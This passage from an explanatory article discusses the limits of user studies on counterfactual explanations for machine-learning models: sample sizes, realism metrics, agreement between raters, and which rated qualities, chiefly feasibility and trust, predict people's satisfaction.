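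Small samples explain some of this failure. Each model was trained on only 24 of the 30 counterfactuals. A linear regression trained on that many, with seven random predictors, would be expected to have an R² of about −0.5 or lower on new data. The researchers calculated that they would need about 89 counterfactuals per dataset to reliably detect a combination that explained 15 per cent of the variation. The study therefore makes a very strong relationship unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one.

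All the counterfactuals also came from the prototype method, which already tries to make records plausible. If they were all similarly realistic, their realism scores would vary little, making it hard to see whether the scores match the ratings. A set that also included obviously unrealistic records would better test whether the metrics can detect them.

The participants were members of the public, and the study did not test their knowledge of the subjects. Someone who knows little about mushrooms may not notice an impossible combination of cap colour and odour. Raters also showed little agreement with one another, which weakens correlations even when a real relationship exists.

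The plausibility question may not have measured realism either, because it asked whether the explanation was plausible, not whether such a mushroom or patient could exist. Participants also tended to answer all five questions alike, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in their ratings, so they may have been expressing a general opinion of each explanation.

More specific questions can reveal differences between methods. Delaney and colleagues describe studies in which Förster's group asked people to rate the typicality, realism and suitability of counterfactuals. Counterfactuals from the group's own method scored higher on all three than those from the Wachter search. The studies did not test whether an automated score could predict these ratings.

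### Which qualities predict satisfaction

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined what people value in a counterfactual, using ratings from 196 people who had each judged the same 30 scenarios. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities.

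A linear regression on those seven qualities explained 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. The two strongest predictors were feasibility (whether the changes are realistic and possible to carry out) and trust (the belief that the changes would have the promised effect). Trust here is a person's opinion, unrelated to the trust score. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for either quality was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Without feasibility and trust, the regression still explained 58 per cent of the variation.

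The high figures are compatible with the poor predictions in the 2026 study because Domnich and colleagues predicted one of a person's ratings from the same person's other ratings, while Liedeker's group predicted average ratings from automated metrics. People who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything. An earlier paper on the same data, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), found that almost all the qualities correlated with one another and suggested that people judge explanations as a whole. The regression therefore cannot show that making a counterfactual more feasible would make people more satisfied.

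Feasibility overlaps with resemblance to real data, but a realistic record can still be infeasible. E cannot become C, for example, because E cannot grow younger. Feasibility also depends on the person. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) point out that users and model designers may disagree about how much effort a change requires. A distance score treats an extra year of education as the same distance for two applicants, even if one of them has far less time or money to study.
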